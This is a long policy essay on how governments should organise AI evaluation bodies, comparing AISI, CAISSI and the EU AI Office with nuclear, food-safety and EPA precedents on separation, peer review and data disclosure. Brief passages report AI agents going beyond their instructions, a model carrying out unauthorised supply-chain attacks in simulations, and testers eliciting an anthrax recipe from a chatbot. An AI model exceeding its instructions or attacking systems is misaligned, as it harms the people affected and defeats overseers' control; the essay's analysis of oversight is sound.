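In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort modelled a firm that has information about itself that the government lacks. Regulators can discover some of this information, but they may hide it in return for a favour. Laffont and Martimort found that the government can prevent such deals more cheaply by splitting the work between regulators who each learn only part of this information.

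A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Suppose a model has one biological and one cyber weakness, and the developer will lose £10 million in delayed sales if either becomes public. If one evaluator has found both, its silence is worth £10 million to the developer. Suppose instead that two evaluators each look for one weakness and neither knows what the other has found. If there is an even chance that the other will report something, one evaluator's silence is worth only £5 million. The developer then has less reason to offer a favour, and the government needs a smaller reward or penalty to keep each evaluator honest. For a state evaluator, the favour would more likely be early access to the next model than money.

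The result depends on the two regulators not sharing what they learn, which is hard to expect of AI evaluators who use the same software and have often worked together. It also assumes that regulators might be corrupt. Dividing the work between honest regulators gains nothing, and they may miss a danger that only someone who has seen both sets of results could notice.

Honest agencies have a different problem. In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Eric Biber (2009) argued that an agency with several goals will tend to neglect those that are hard to measure and that conflict with its main one. The US Forest Service, for example, could count the timber it sold much more easily than the wildlife habitat it preserved. AISI can count the models it has tested, and its department reported more than 30. Nobody publishes a count of the tests AISI has found to be invalid, and looking for invalid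 tests would slow down the testing.

Giving the neglected goal to another agency ensures that somebody cares about it. But Biber pointed out that this moves the conflict from inside one agency to between two, and someone must still choose between their demands. Even excellent reports from a validation agency might have no effect if the agency had no power to stop AISI from using a test.

The main argument against separation is the loss of shared expertise. The people who build a test never document much of what they know about its weaknesses. If the builders work in another building for another employer, the assessors may learn about a weakness only after relying on the test.

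### What American law requires

The US Constitution does not generally require an agency to separate investigation from decision. Wisconsin's medical examining board investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, and then planned its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence. Larkin argued that the board could not fairly judge charges it had investigated. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that officials are honest and held that combining the two functions is not in itself unfair. A challenger has to show that the risk of actual bias or prejudgement is too high in the particular circumstances.

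This standard is harder for a challenger to meet than the EU's test of legitimate doubt. It also applies only when the government takes something from a person, such as a licence, so it would not obviously cover an advisory report on an AI model.

Congress often requires more separation than the Constitution does. Since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act has barred staff who investigate or prosecute certain formal cases from helping to decide them. The rule exempts the heads of the agency, who may approve an investigation and later decide the case. A similar rule inside an AI evaluator would also fail to separate the roles of the people who run it.

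### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, American law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a nuclear power industry and to license its reactors. The agency also paid for most research on reactor safety. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), by two historians at the AEC's successor, describes the consequences. The regulatory staff relied on the AEC's reactor development division for safety research. The division's director, Milton Shaw, prioritized a new type of reactor, the breeder, over further safety work on the reactors that utilities were already building.

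In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach the core of a model reactor. The AEC held long public hearings on emergency cooling from 1972, where some scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the official assurances.

In 1973 the AEC's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, tried an internal separation by taking safety research away from Shaw's division. Congress went further the next year and abolished the agency. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and reactor development to what later became part of the Department of Energy, separating regulation from promotion. But it kept research and regulation together by giving the NRC its own research office, so that the regulator could check the industry's safety claims.

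The new NRC inherited a large study of reactor accidents that the AEC had commissioned in 1972. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study, and the NRC published the final version in 1975 with a summary that compared the danger from a hundred reactors to the danger from meteorites. After criticism in Congress, the NRC asked an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was an advance, but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results and the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

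The hypothetical institute may have to do much the same, keeping the written test as a rough screen and withdrawing what it told ministers. The NRC took more than three years to do this. The split probably made the withdrawal easier, since the NRC had not commissioned the study. But it did not remove the conflict, because Saul Levine, who had directed the study's staff at the AEC, was by then running the NRC's research office.

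Most of the NRC's other staff had also come from the AEC. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the NRC's regulation. The split caused other problems. The Department of Energy inherited the national laboratories, so the NRC had to buy much of its research from the department that promoted reactors. An agency whose only job was safety also had little reason to care about the benefits of nuclear power. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit those benefits. By Biber's argument, a government that splits two goals between agencies can expect each agency to neglect the other's goal.

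### Assessment and decision in European food safety

In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE. A European Parliament inquiry criticised the European Commission for putting the beef market ahead of public health. The Commission moved its scientific committees away from the officials who ran farm policy, and in 2002 the EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) as a separate agency. EFSA assesses risks, the Commission then proposes what to do, and national governments usually vote on the proposal.

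The arrangement makes it easier to see who is responsible for what. In July 2023 EFSA found no critical concern that would prevent the EU from renewing its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate, though it listed gaps in the data. National governments twice failed to reach the majority needed either to renew or to refuse, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. Opponents of the renewal could tell whether they disagreed with EFSA's toxicology or with the Commission's choice. Governments have also refused to support genetically modified crops that EFSA considered safe, and they had to do so openly instead of pressing the scientists to find a hazard.

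The main drawback of separation is delay. The EU took 20 months to ban BPA after EFSA published its opinion, not counting EFSA's own review. About five generations of AI models come out in that time.

EFSA also does little research and mostly relies on studies from the companies that want approval. A 2019 EU law partly addressed this by letting the Commission ask EFSA to commission a publicly funded study to verify the evidence when there is serious controversy or the results conflict. Under a similar rule, ministers in the running example could order a larger laboratory trial without leaving the institute to decide whether its own test needed one.

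EFSA can work with so little research of its own because a company must submit studies before it can sell a pesticide or a food additive. AISI has no equivalent legal requirement to rely on. If it gave up research and waited for developers to send evidence, it would depend on what they chose to share.

### The EPA's research office and its replacement

For most of the EPA's history, its Office of Research and Development was separate from the offices that wrote its rules on air, water and chemicals. The research office could study a hazard for years before anyone proposed a rule, and its scientists did not work for the officials who would have to defend the rule in court. The separation could also make the research office slow. It began reassessing formaldehyde in the late 1990s and finished in 2024, partly because outside reviewers found serious faults in an early draft and partly because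 political appointees delayed the work.

The separation did not protect the office from the president. According to SEJ's *An EPA Researcher Details the Agency’s Assault on Science* (2026), the administration began closing projects on climate change and environmental justice in January 2025, while the office still existed. The administration fired Thomas Luben, an air-quality researcher with 18 years at the agency, for objecting.

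The EPA then replaced the whole office. Nextgov's *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026) dates the closure to July 2025, although the EPA did not formally notify Congress until the following February. Some researchers moved to the offices that write rules, and others joined a smaller Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions within the office of the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin. *New EPA science office comes under Congress' gaze* (Bogardus, 2026) notes that Zeldin has more direct authority over the new office than he had over the old one.

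Maureen Gwinn, the new office's senior scientist, wrote a memo setting out a "no surprises" policy that required the office's scientific activities to have the support of "appropriate political leadership". In June 2026, Gwinn told a House subcommittee that the policy was meant to ensure research agreed with the administration's priorities, and that some work touching on subjects in executive orders had been delayed. This is good evidence of political control because it comes from the official who set up the procedure, though Gwinn gave no examples of delayed projects.

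Nextgov also reported a count by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers. The group counted 61 peer-reviewed studies published by EPA scientists in 2026 by early May, compared with 339 in all of 2024. At that rate they would publish about 180 in the year, a little over half the 2024 total. Departures, new approvals and a change of priorities could each explain part of the fall. Journals often take many months to publish a paper, so some of the 61 probably date from before the closure and the full effect may be larger.

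Republicans on the committee defended the change. Brian Babin, the full committee's chair, said placing researchers beside rulemaking staff would let them talk earlier and avoid duplication. Franklin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Scott Franklin at EPA Research Science Hearing*, hoped for faster decisions but warned against overloading scientists. *Science Is 'Alive and Well' at This Trump Admin Agency* (Arcand, 2026) gives the view of the EPA, which pointed to its continuing research on microplastics and on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. When Babin asked whether science at the agency had improved or declined, Gwinn said it was too early to tell.

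Babin makes a reasonable argument for moving scientists into the offices that write rules, but it does not explain why the others needed to work for the administrator or why their research needed political support. The EPA made both changes at once, so it will be hard to tell later whether integration itself helped or harmed the research.

### CAISSI's move towards the White House

CAISSI has never had much separation between research, assessment and decision, since it is a small unit several levels down in the Commerce Department. Two former officials who did not want to be named told the Associated Press that it reported informally to the White House, in a story ABC News carried in November 2026. Critics feared that the White House might have findings altered or muted to please the technology industry. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

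According to an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on the news site The Information, the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months before, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made AI decisions.

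In September, Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI. If the plan goes ahead, Cairncross will help run the American evaluator and help decide when a foreign evaluator may check its conclusions.

The center is badly placed to resist pressure. In April the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the center's parent agency, has since filled in. A permanent director with a fixed term could at least refuse an improper request. Refusing is harder for an acting director who also has NIST's much larger budget to protect.

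Others told the AP that working near the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible. A finding about a dangerous model is of little use if nobody with authority reads it, and Kratsios told Congress in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. But the center's allocation was still $10 million in November, months after Kratsios had begun helping to manage it, and nobody has reported any new money since it moved closer to the White House. Congress sets budgets slowly, so this is weak evidence that the move will never bring more.

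### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves possible

Congress might once have protected an AI evaluator by making it an independent commission whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out that design for most agencies with real power. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, because their service did not fit the administration's priorities. The Court held, six to three, that the president may remove such officials at will, overruling a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect them.

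The FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them. The Court held that these are executive powers, and that anyone who exercises such powers on the president's behalf must be removable by the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The NRC is very likely one of them, since it licenses reactors, so the independence that Congress gave it in 1974 is also in doubt.

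The ruling changes little for CAISSI immediately, because its director never had this protection. The Federation of American Scientists is probably right that the Court has weakened neutral regulators, but the Court left more room for a body that only tests and reports. It noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 election law case. *Buckley* allowed people appointed by Congress to do essentially investigative and informative work, but not to enforce the law.

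Congress could put some AI evaluation in the legislative branch, where the Government Accountability Office already sits. The head of that office serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. A similar office for AI could check CAISI's methods and report to Congress, but it could not order developers to do anything. Developers might also refuse to show it unreleased models, so it would be better at reviewing tests than at running them.

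The Congressional Research Service lists other options. Congress could require Senate confirmation of an agency's head, or a quorum before a commission acts. It could also prescribe procedures, which the Court has never questioned when they apply generally. Voting rules would suit a body that approves test methods once a year better than one that may have six days to report on a new model.

### The House bills on CAISSI

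The bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would establish the center in law but not give it much independence. The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte, had sponsors from both parties and won the committee's unanimous approval, Roll Call reported. Under the text from the House Science Committee (2026), the commerce secretary must appoint a director with suitable experience within three months, acting through the under secretary who runs NIST. The appointment provisions set no fixed term and do not limit dismissal.

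Obernolte's main argument was continuity. At a hearing that MeriTalk covered, he called it unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency and described the center's evaluations as part of a "toolbox" for industry-specific regulators. A law would make the center harder to abolish but would do less to protect the independence of its findings, because a president who could not close the center could still replace its director.

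According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the bill would deny the center any new regulatory or enforcement power for five years. That may reduce safety, but it would help keep the center to investigating and informing, the work that Congress can most safely shield from the president. The bill would also let the secretary study whether to move the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

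Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a broader draft in which the commerce secretary would again appoint the director and the center would write voluntary guidance. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would also certify the private organisations that audit large developers, and those developers would have to hire one. Deciding who may carry out a compulsory audit looks much more like executive power than publishing a test score does. Under *Slaughter*, each power that makes the center more useful against companies may therefore make it harder for Congress to protect the center from the White House.

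The center's roles would also begin to overlap. If it certified auditors partly on whether they used its tests, an auditor who thought the tests were poor would have a reason not to say so. The staff who certify auditors should at least be in a separate unit from the staff who design tests.

### Whether AISI should have a basis in law

Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter*, and Parliament can make a public body as independent as it likes. In November 2024 Peter Kyle said the government would legislate to turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Ministers later became less definite. When asked about statutory powers in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark pointed to existing regulators, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The government gave the Lords a similar answer that October.

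AISI's status is a simpler question than its powers. Parliament could protect AISI's findings without letting it compel anyone, as it did for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances. A 2011 law lets that office decide how to do its work, and the chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. The separation is incomplete because the Treasury still funds the office, but a chancellor who dislikes a forecast has to dispute it in public.

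Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and Leung's work covered economic growth as well as security. When Leung stepped back, the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would become AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI's directors can also raise concerns directly with the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

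This access has clear benefits and does not show that anyone has softened a result, but it means ministers have few other sources of advice. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament in September, AI minister Narayan (2026) relied on AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The same statement covered the incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, including AISI's own. An adviser who helps write the government's strategy will also find it harder to report that the strategy is failing.

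Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to support British firms that test and certify AI systems, an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI would help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, while the existing national accreditation body would certify the firms. Separating these two roles is sensible. But if Biber's argument is right, AISI would gradually come to care more about the industry's growth than about the validity of the tests, because sales are easier to measure.

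### The European Commission's three roles

The separation between the European Commission's research funding, model testing and enforcement is fairly weak. When the Commission organised its AI Office in 2024, it created separate units for excellence in AI and robotics (which deals with research), regulation and compliance, AI safety, and innovation policy. But all of these units belong to the same office, inside the department that is also responsible for helping Europe's digital industries grow.

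The Commission has also begun to buy methods for its own enforcement. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. If the AI Office later bases a case on one of these methods, a single department will have bought the method, used it and recommended the penalty.

There are two outside checks. The Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, but that requirement does not cover dependence on the Commission's research money.

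The Commission could separate these functions further without a new law. The safety unit could submit each test to reviewers from outside the department before using it in a case, and the research unit could stay out of the decision to use it. The EFSA model separates them more completely, but following it would require the EU to create a new agency and recruit enough specialists for it. The AI Office needs those specialists now because its powers are already in force.

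### The case for keeping research and regulation together

In 2023, before AISI existed, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a think tank, proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel. It would study advanced AI systems, identify the right evaluations, and become the "brain" of a British and eventually an international regulator. TBI wrote that "regulation is research; research is regulation." It argued that nobody yet understands AI models well enough to write lasting rules for them, and that regulators have to keep doing research because they keep discovering new capabilities in existing models.

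The history of the AEC supports part of this. Its regulatory staff suffered because they did not control safety research, and Congress responded by giving the new regulator a research office. The EU's 2019 food law also suggests that an assessor sometimes needs new experiments as well as the studies that companies send. An AI evaluator that did no research would be worse off than either, because its subject changes faster.

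TBI wanted Sentinel to study safety, but also to support new kinds of algorithm that might match existing models while being easier to control. That would make it an AI developer, with a reason to judge its own inventions more kindly than their competitors. The AEC had a similar interest in the breeder reactor. TBI also suggested that the leader of a frontier AI company might run the laboratory, and that Sentinel could offer public data to companies that cooperated. Each idea has practical advantages, but together they would give the regulator its own product and close ties to the industry.

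TBI's red lines for the project included enough money to work at the frontier, freedom from bureaucracy, a technical leader and strong security, but not a separate body to check Sentinel's tests. TBI's own argument that the science is too immature for fixed rules is a good reason to have one, because nobody can assume that the regulator's current test is right if the science is that immature.

The EPA's reorganisation shows another risk. TBI and Babin made similar arguments for bringing researchers closer to the people who use their findings, but some of the EPA's scientists ended up closer to the agency's political head instead. A government that wants the benefits TBI describes should put researchers next to the staff who run tests and keep both groups at some distance from ministers.

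The hypothetical institute should therefore keep its laboratory and testing staff together, so that they can find out why the written test and the trial gave different results. Another body should decide whether the institute may keep using the test as evidence about novices, because the institute is too attached to it. Ministers should then decide what to require of the developer and give their reasons, including any economic ones, under their own names.

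## Outside review and open data when tests are secret

The hypothetical institute will probably keep some stake in its written test, however a government arranges its funding and staff. But the argument against letting it judge that test also depended on outsiders being unable to readily check its judgement, and openness makes such checks easier. If other scientists can examine the evidence, the institute will struggle to defend a bad test, even if it still wants the test to succeed. This works only if outsiders see the right material, and an AI evaluator has good reasons to keep some of it secret.

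### What each kind of disclosure can detect

| What the agency publishes | In the running example | What outsiders can detect | What they will still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | The institute paid for the test and has vouched for it to ministers | A reason to look harder at the institute's judgement | Whether that judgement is wrong |
| Methods | How the team wrote the questions and how staff score the answers | A test that does not suit its purpose | Mistakes in carrying out the method |
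| Data | The questions, the model's answers and the marks | Wrong answer keys, miscounting, and conclusions that depend on one choice of analysis | Studies that the institute left out |
| Results | Every score, including unwelcome ones | Findings that contradict one another | Whether the scores mean anything |

Declaring interests is the easiest kind of disclosure and detects the least. It may even do harm. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When they had to disclose this, they recommended higher values than advisers with the same incentive who did not disclose it, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Advising a minister differs greatly from estimating the value of coins, but the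 experiment is a reason not to treat a declaration of interests as a remedy in itself.

Publishing results has a different weakness, because outsiders can't tell that a result is missing unless they also have a list of the studies the agency began.

### The duties in the American peer-review bulletin

Under the White House budget office's 2004 bulletin, published in the Federal Register, an agency shares its data with a few reviewers and publishes their verdict. The bulletin's strictest rules cover "highly influential scientific assessments", which could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year or are novel, controversial or precedent-setting. An official finding that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon might well qualify on both grounds.

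For such an assessment, the agency may not use its own employees as reviewers. It must write the reviewers' instructions (the charge) before it chooses them, and it must give them access to the key studies, data and models, which is more than many journals give their reviewers. It must then publish the charge, the reviewers' names, their report and its own written reply. The agency can reject the advice, but it must do so publicly. It need not reveal who made which comment, which gives the reviewers some protection. The reviewers advise only on the science, and the government decides how much uncertainty is acceptable.

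The bulletin has large gaps where AI is concerned. It exempts urgent health and safety findings, as well as some national security information if review would interfere with secrecy or promptness. It also applies only to information that an agency releases to the public, so it doesn't require review of findings shared only within the government. An evaluator that stops publishing is therefore no longer required by the bulletin to have its work reviewed, at the point when outsiders are least able to notice a mistake.

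Two of its allowances would suit an AI evaluator. An agency can hold a rigorous but confidential review before it releases a sensitive assessment. If a deadline makes that impossible, the agency head can defer the review, which the agency should hold as soon as it can after release.

### How the National Academies changed an EPA assessment

The EPA's assessment of formaldehyde, a chemical used in wood glues and embalming, shows what outside review can achieve and how long it can take. In June 2010 the agency released a draft of about a thousand pages, which linked inhaled formaldehyde to leukaemia as well as to cancers of the nose and throat. Senator David Vitter of Louisiana had held up the confirmation of a senior EPA official until the agency agreed to send the draft to the National Academies. The EPA paid for the review, but the Academies chose the committee.

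The committee reported in April 2011. It agreed that formaldehyde can cause cancer in the upper part of the throat, but thought the EPA had not adequately supported its conclusion about leukaemia. More broadly, it complained that the draft did not explain clearly how staff had found the relevant studies, judged their quality and weighed them against each other. Other EPA assessments had the same faults, so the committee added a chapter on improving the whole programme. Congress then told the EPA to follow that advice, and in 2014 another Academies committee found that the agency had made substantial progress.

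In April 2022 the EPA again concluded, in a new draft, that formaldehyde causes a form of leukaemia, but it documented its reasoning much more fully. A new committee reported in 2023 that the evidence supported the main conclusions, though it asked for clearer explanations in places.

Review therefore changed the EPA's methods more than its conclusion. A scientist would call that a success, but a manufacturer that wanted to avoid regulation might also have been pleased, because thirteen years passed between the first committee's report and the final assessment in 2024. Political appointees, not the reviewers, caused some of that delay, but an AI evaluator could not wait that long. The chapter on methods is worth copying because it improved many later assessments.

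### Access to data and the register of studies

The Academies' committees could ask the EPA for its reasoning. Critics of the Harvard Six Cities study, the research behind the 1997 limits on fine particles, wanted the raw data. In October 1998 Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama had a provision added to a spending law that would let the public use freedom-of-information requests to obtain data from federally funded research at universities and non-profits.

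The budget office interpreted the Shelby Amendment narrowly. Its 1999 rules allowed the public to request only data behind findings that an agency had used in an action with the force of law, and allowed researchers to withhold trade secrets and private medical information. Those exceptions would have protected the health records at the centre of the Six Cities argument. The Health Effects Institute mostly settled that argument with a reanalysis in which a trusted team examined the confidential records. The amendment would do even less for AI, because an advisory report by CAISSI has no legal force.

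The European Union has made it harder to hide a study. In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban the weedkiller glyphosate and to stop regulators from relying on unpublished industry research. The resulting food law, which has applied since March 2021, requires companies and laboratories to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of a study before it starts. EFSA can then compare these notifications with the studies a company submits. A company that leaves out a study or fails to register one without a good reason can face months of delay. EFSA also publishes the studies, apart from confidential details, and invites comments on them.

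There is good evidence that the law addressed a real problem. In 2023 Axel Mie and Christina Rudén examined 35 studies that companies had submitted to American regulators on whether pesticides harm the developing brain. The companies had not disclosed nine of them to the European authorities. Evidence on the law's effects is much thinner, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison for applications under the new rules. The law covers only studies commissioned since March 2021, and a pesticide can take years to get from a laboratory to a decision. The duty applies to studies meant to support a European application, so European authorities could still miss a study that a company commissioned only for American regulators.

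A register is the easiest of these measures to transfer to AI. An evaluator could list each test with a start date and a vague title such as "biological misuse, written questions" without helping anyone build a weapon. If the evaluator had listed forty tests and published eleven results, Parliament could ask about the other twenty-nine.

### When openness becomes a reason to exclude evidence

In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies of how much of a pollutant causes harm if outsiders couldn't obtain the underlying data. Supporters argued that people who pay for expensive regulations should be able to check the science. Critics replied that much of the best evidence on pollution comes from volunteers whose medical records researchers have promised to protect. The rule could have reduced the weight given to the Six Cities study, even though an independent team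 had already audited it. The head of the EPA, a political appointee, could also have chosen which confidential studies to exempt.

A federal court in Montana vacated the rule on 1 February 2021, less than four weeks after the EPA published it. The agency had relied on a power to make rules about its internal procedures, and the judge found that this rule went beyond that. The new administration then asked the court to vacate it, so the court never decided whether the rule was good science. The critics still seem to have been right, because the rule treated public data as the only way to check a study when the Health Effects Institute had already shown another.

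Such a rule would be worse if applied to AI. Ministers who gave full weight only to tests with public questions would discount most serious tests of biological risk and rely on tests that developers could have used in training.

An executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, again told agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings. It also required science to be reproducible, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest. Few scientists would object to those aims, but thousands signed an open letter against the order, mainly because it puts a senior political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations. An appointee who dislikes a finding can nearly always find some uncertainty that its authors should have discussed more fully.

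Agencies published their plans for applying the order in the summer of 2025. The order now requires EPA scientists to be open about their data, but they are less free to choose what they study because the agency's "no surprises" policy requires research to have political support. The order has done little to open up AI testing, because it makes exceptions for national security and confidential business information. The White House has kept its own framework for testing AI models secret, probably without breaking the order.

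### What AISI publishes and withholds

The AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, said in an early statement of its approach that it kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of its tests. It aimed to publish only selected results. Its first results, released in May 2024, identified five models only by colours such as red and purple, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Customers could therefore learn that some leading models had weak safeguards, but couldn't tell which models these were.

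The AI Security Institute (AISI) has become more open since then. In September 2026 it named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a model that had carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. It has also released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a long test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* describes a public analysis of two years of its testing.

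The New York Times reported that AISI still keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. The newspaper's journalists watched AISI staff get a chatbot to provide a recipe for anthrax, and agreed not to name the model for safety reasons. That was sensible, since naming it would have told would-be attackers which model to use. It also spared the developer some embarrassment, and an institute that needs the developer's cooperation would have been tempted to withhold the name anyway. A reader cannot tell which motive mattered more.

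AISI is fairly open about its tools and increasingly open about results, but outsiders do not know how it selects what to publish. It could fix much of this by reporting each year how many evaluations it completed, how many it published, and how many it withheld for each reason. Outsiders could then see, for example, whether it withheld more results to protect commercial confidentiality than to keep dangerous biology secret.

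### CAISSI's halt to public reports

The American center, by contrast, has become less open. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center, then still called CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The center would continue to evaluate models and work with other agencies.

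The Journal's unnamed sources linked the decision to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House gave no detailed public reason. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Budd, a Republican, supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let the center publish as much as possible. He said the center's public work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had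 helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

Concern about misuse is a good reason to withhold instructions for an attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold a score, a comparison between models or an account of how well the safeguards held up. Yet Congress was still asking about the pause in August, and the center had not resumed publishing its research by November, when the Associated Press described its situation in the story carried by ABC News.

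The center still publishes advice on methods, most recently NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released for comment on 24 November. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the practices it recommends are good, but they cannot check whether the center follows them.

The White House has been just as secretive about its voluntary framework for testing new models. On 3 August it announced that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

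Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records under the freedom-of-information law, and in September the government handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who read them, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the metrics, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one.

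### What happened when several institutes ran the same tests

Governments can check one another's work without publishing everything. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. One test used school mathematics problems and another reading questions, some of which have no answer in the text. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores.

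| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after checking | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes shared their code and the model's answers to find out why the mathematics scores differed. They traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

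On the reading test, the American team gave the model more detailed instructions, let it reason step by step, and got a score more than nine points higher than the British team's. Neither team had made a mistake. An institute working alone could report either score in good faith, and a reader who saw only that score could not tell how much it depended on such choices.

A second exercise in early 2025 examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third was much larger and tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Its participants came from eight countries and the European Commission.

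The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes two problems that, in a test of dangerous abilities, would tend to make a dangerous model look safer. Institutes often use one AI model to judge another's behaviour, but the two judge models in this exercise disagreed with human assessors in about 23% and 28% of cases, and for most languages they were too lenient. In the cybersecurity tests, the models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were.

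Full publication also lets readers catch mistakes. According to AISI's summary, raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, hurt model F and barely affected model E. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, so the summary probably has the labels switched. This matters little for two anonymous models, but the same mistake in a secret briefing on two named companies could do real damage, and far fewer people could notice it.

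These exercises are good evidence that joint testing finds errors in how tests are run. They are weaker evidence about secret tests, because the first and third exercises relied almost entirely on public ones. They also could not show whether a test measures the right thing. The United States is not listed as a participant in the third exercise, although the cybersecurity work used an American version of one of the tests. The country is still a member of the network, which completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

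### Cleared reviewers, sealed questions and delayed release

For tests that have to stay secret, the closest substitute for open data is a panel of outside reviewers with security clearance. They would see the questions, the model's answers and the scoring, as the Health Effects Institute's team saw the Harvard records. They would need to read only a random sample. If one in ten of the official answers is wrong, a sample of 40 questions has a 98.5% chance of including at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). If only one in fifty is wrong, the chance falls to about 55%, but errors that rare would barely change the score.

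The weakness is that the government decides who gets a clearance and can take it away. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency who had rejected the president's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A reviewer who remembers that may hold back criticism. Including members cleared by an allied government would help, since no single government could then dismiss the whole panel.

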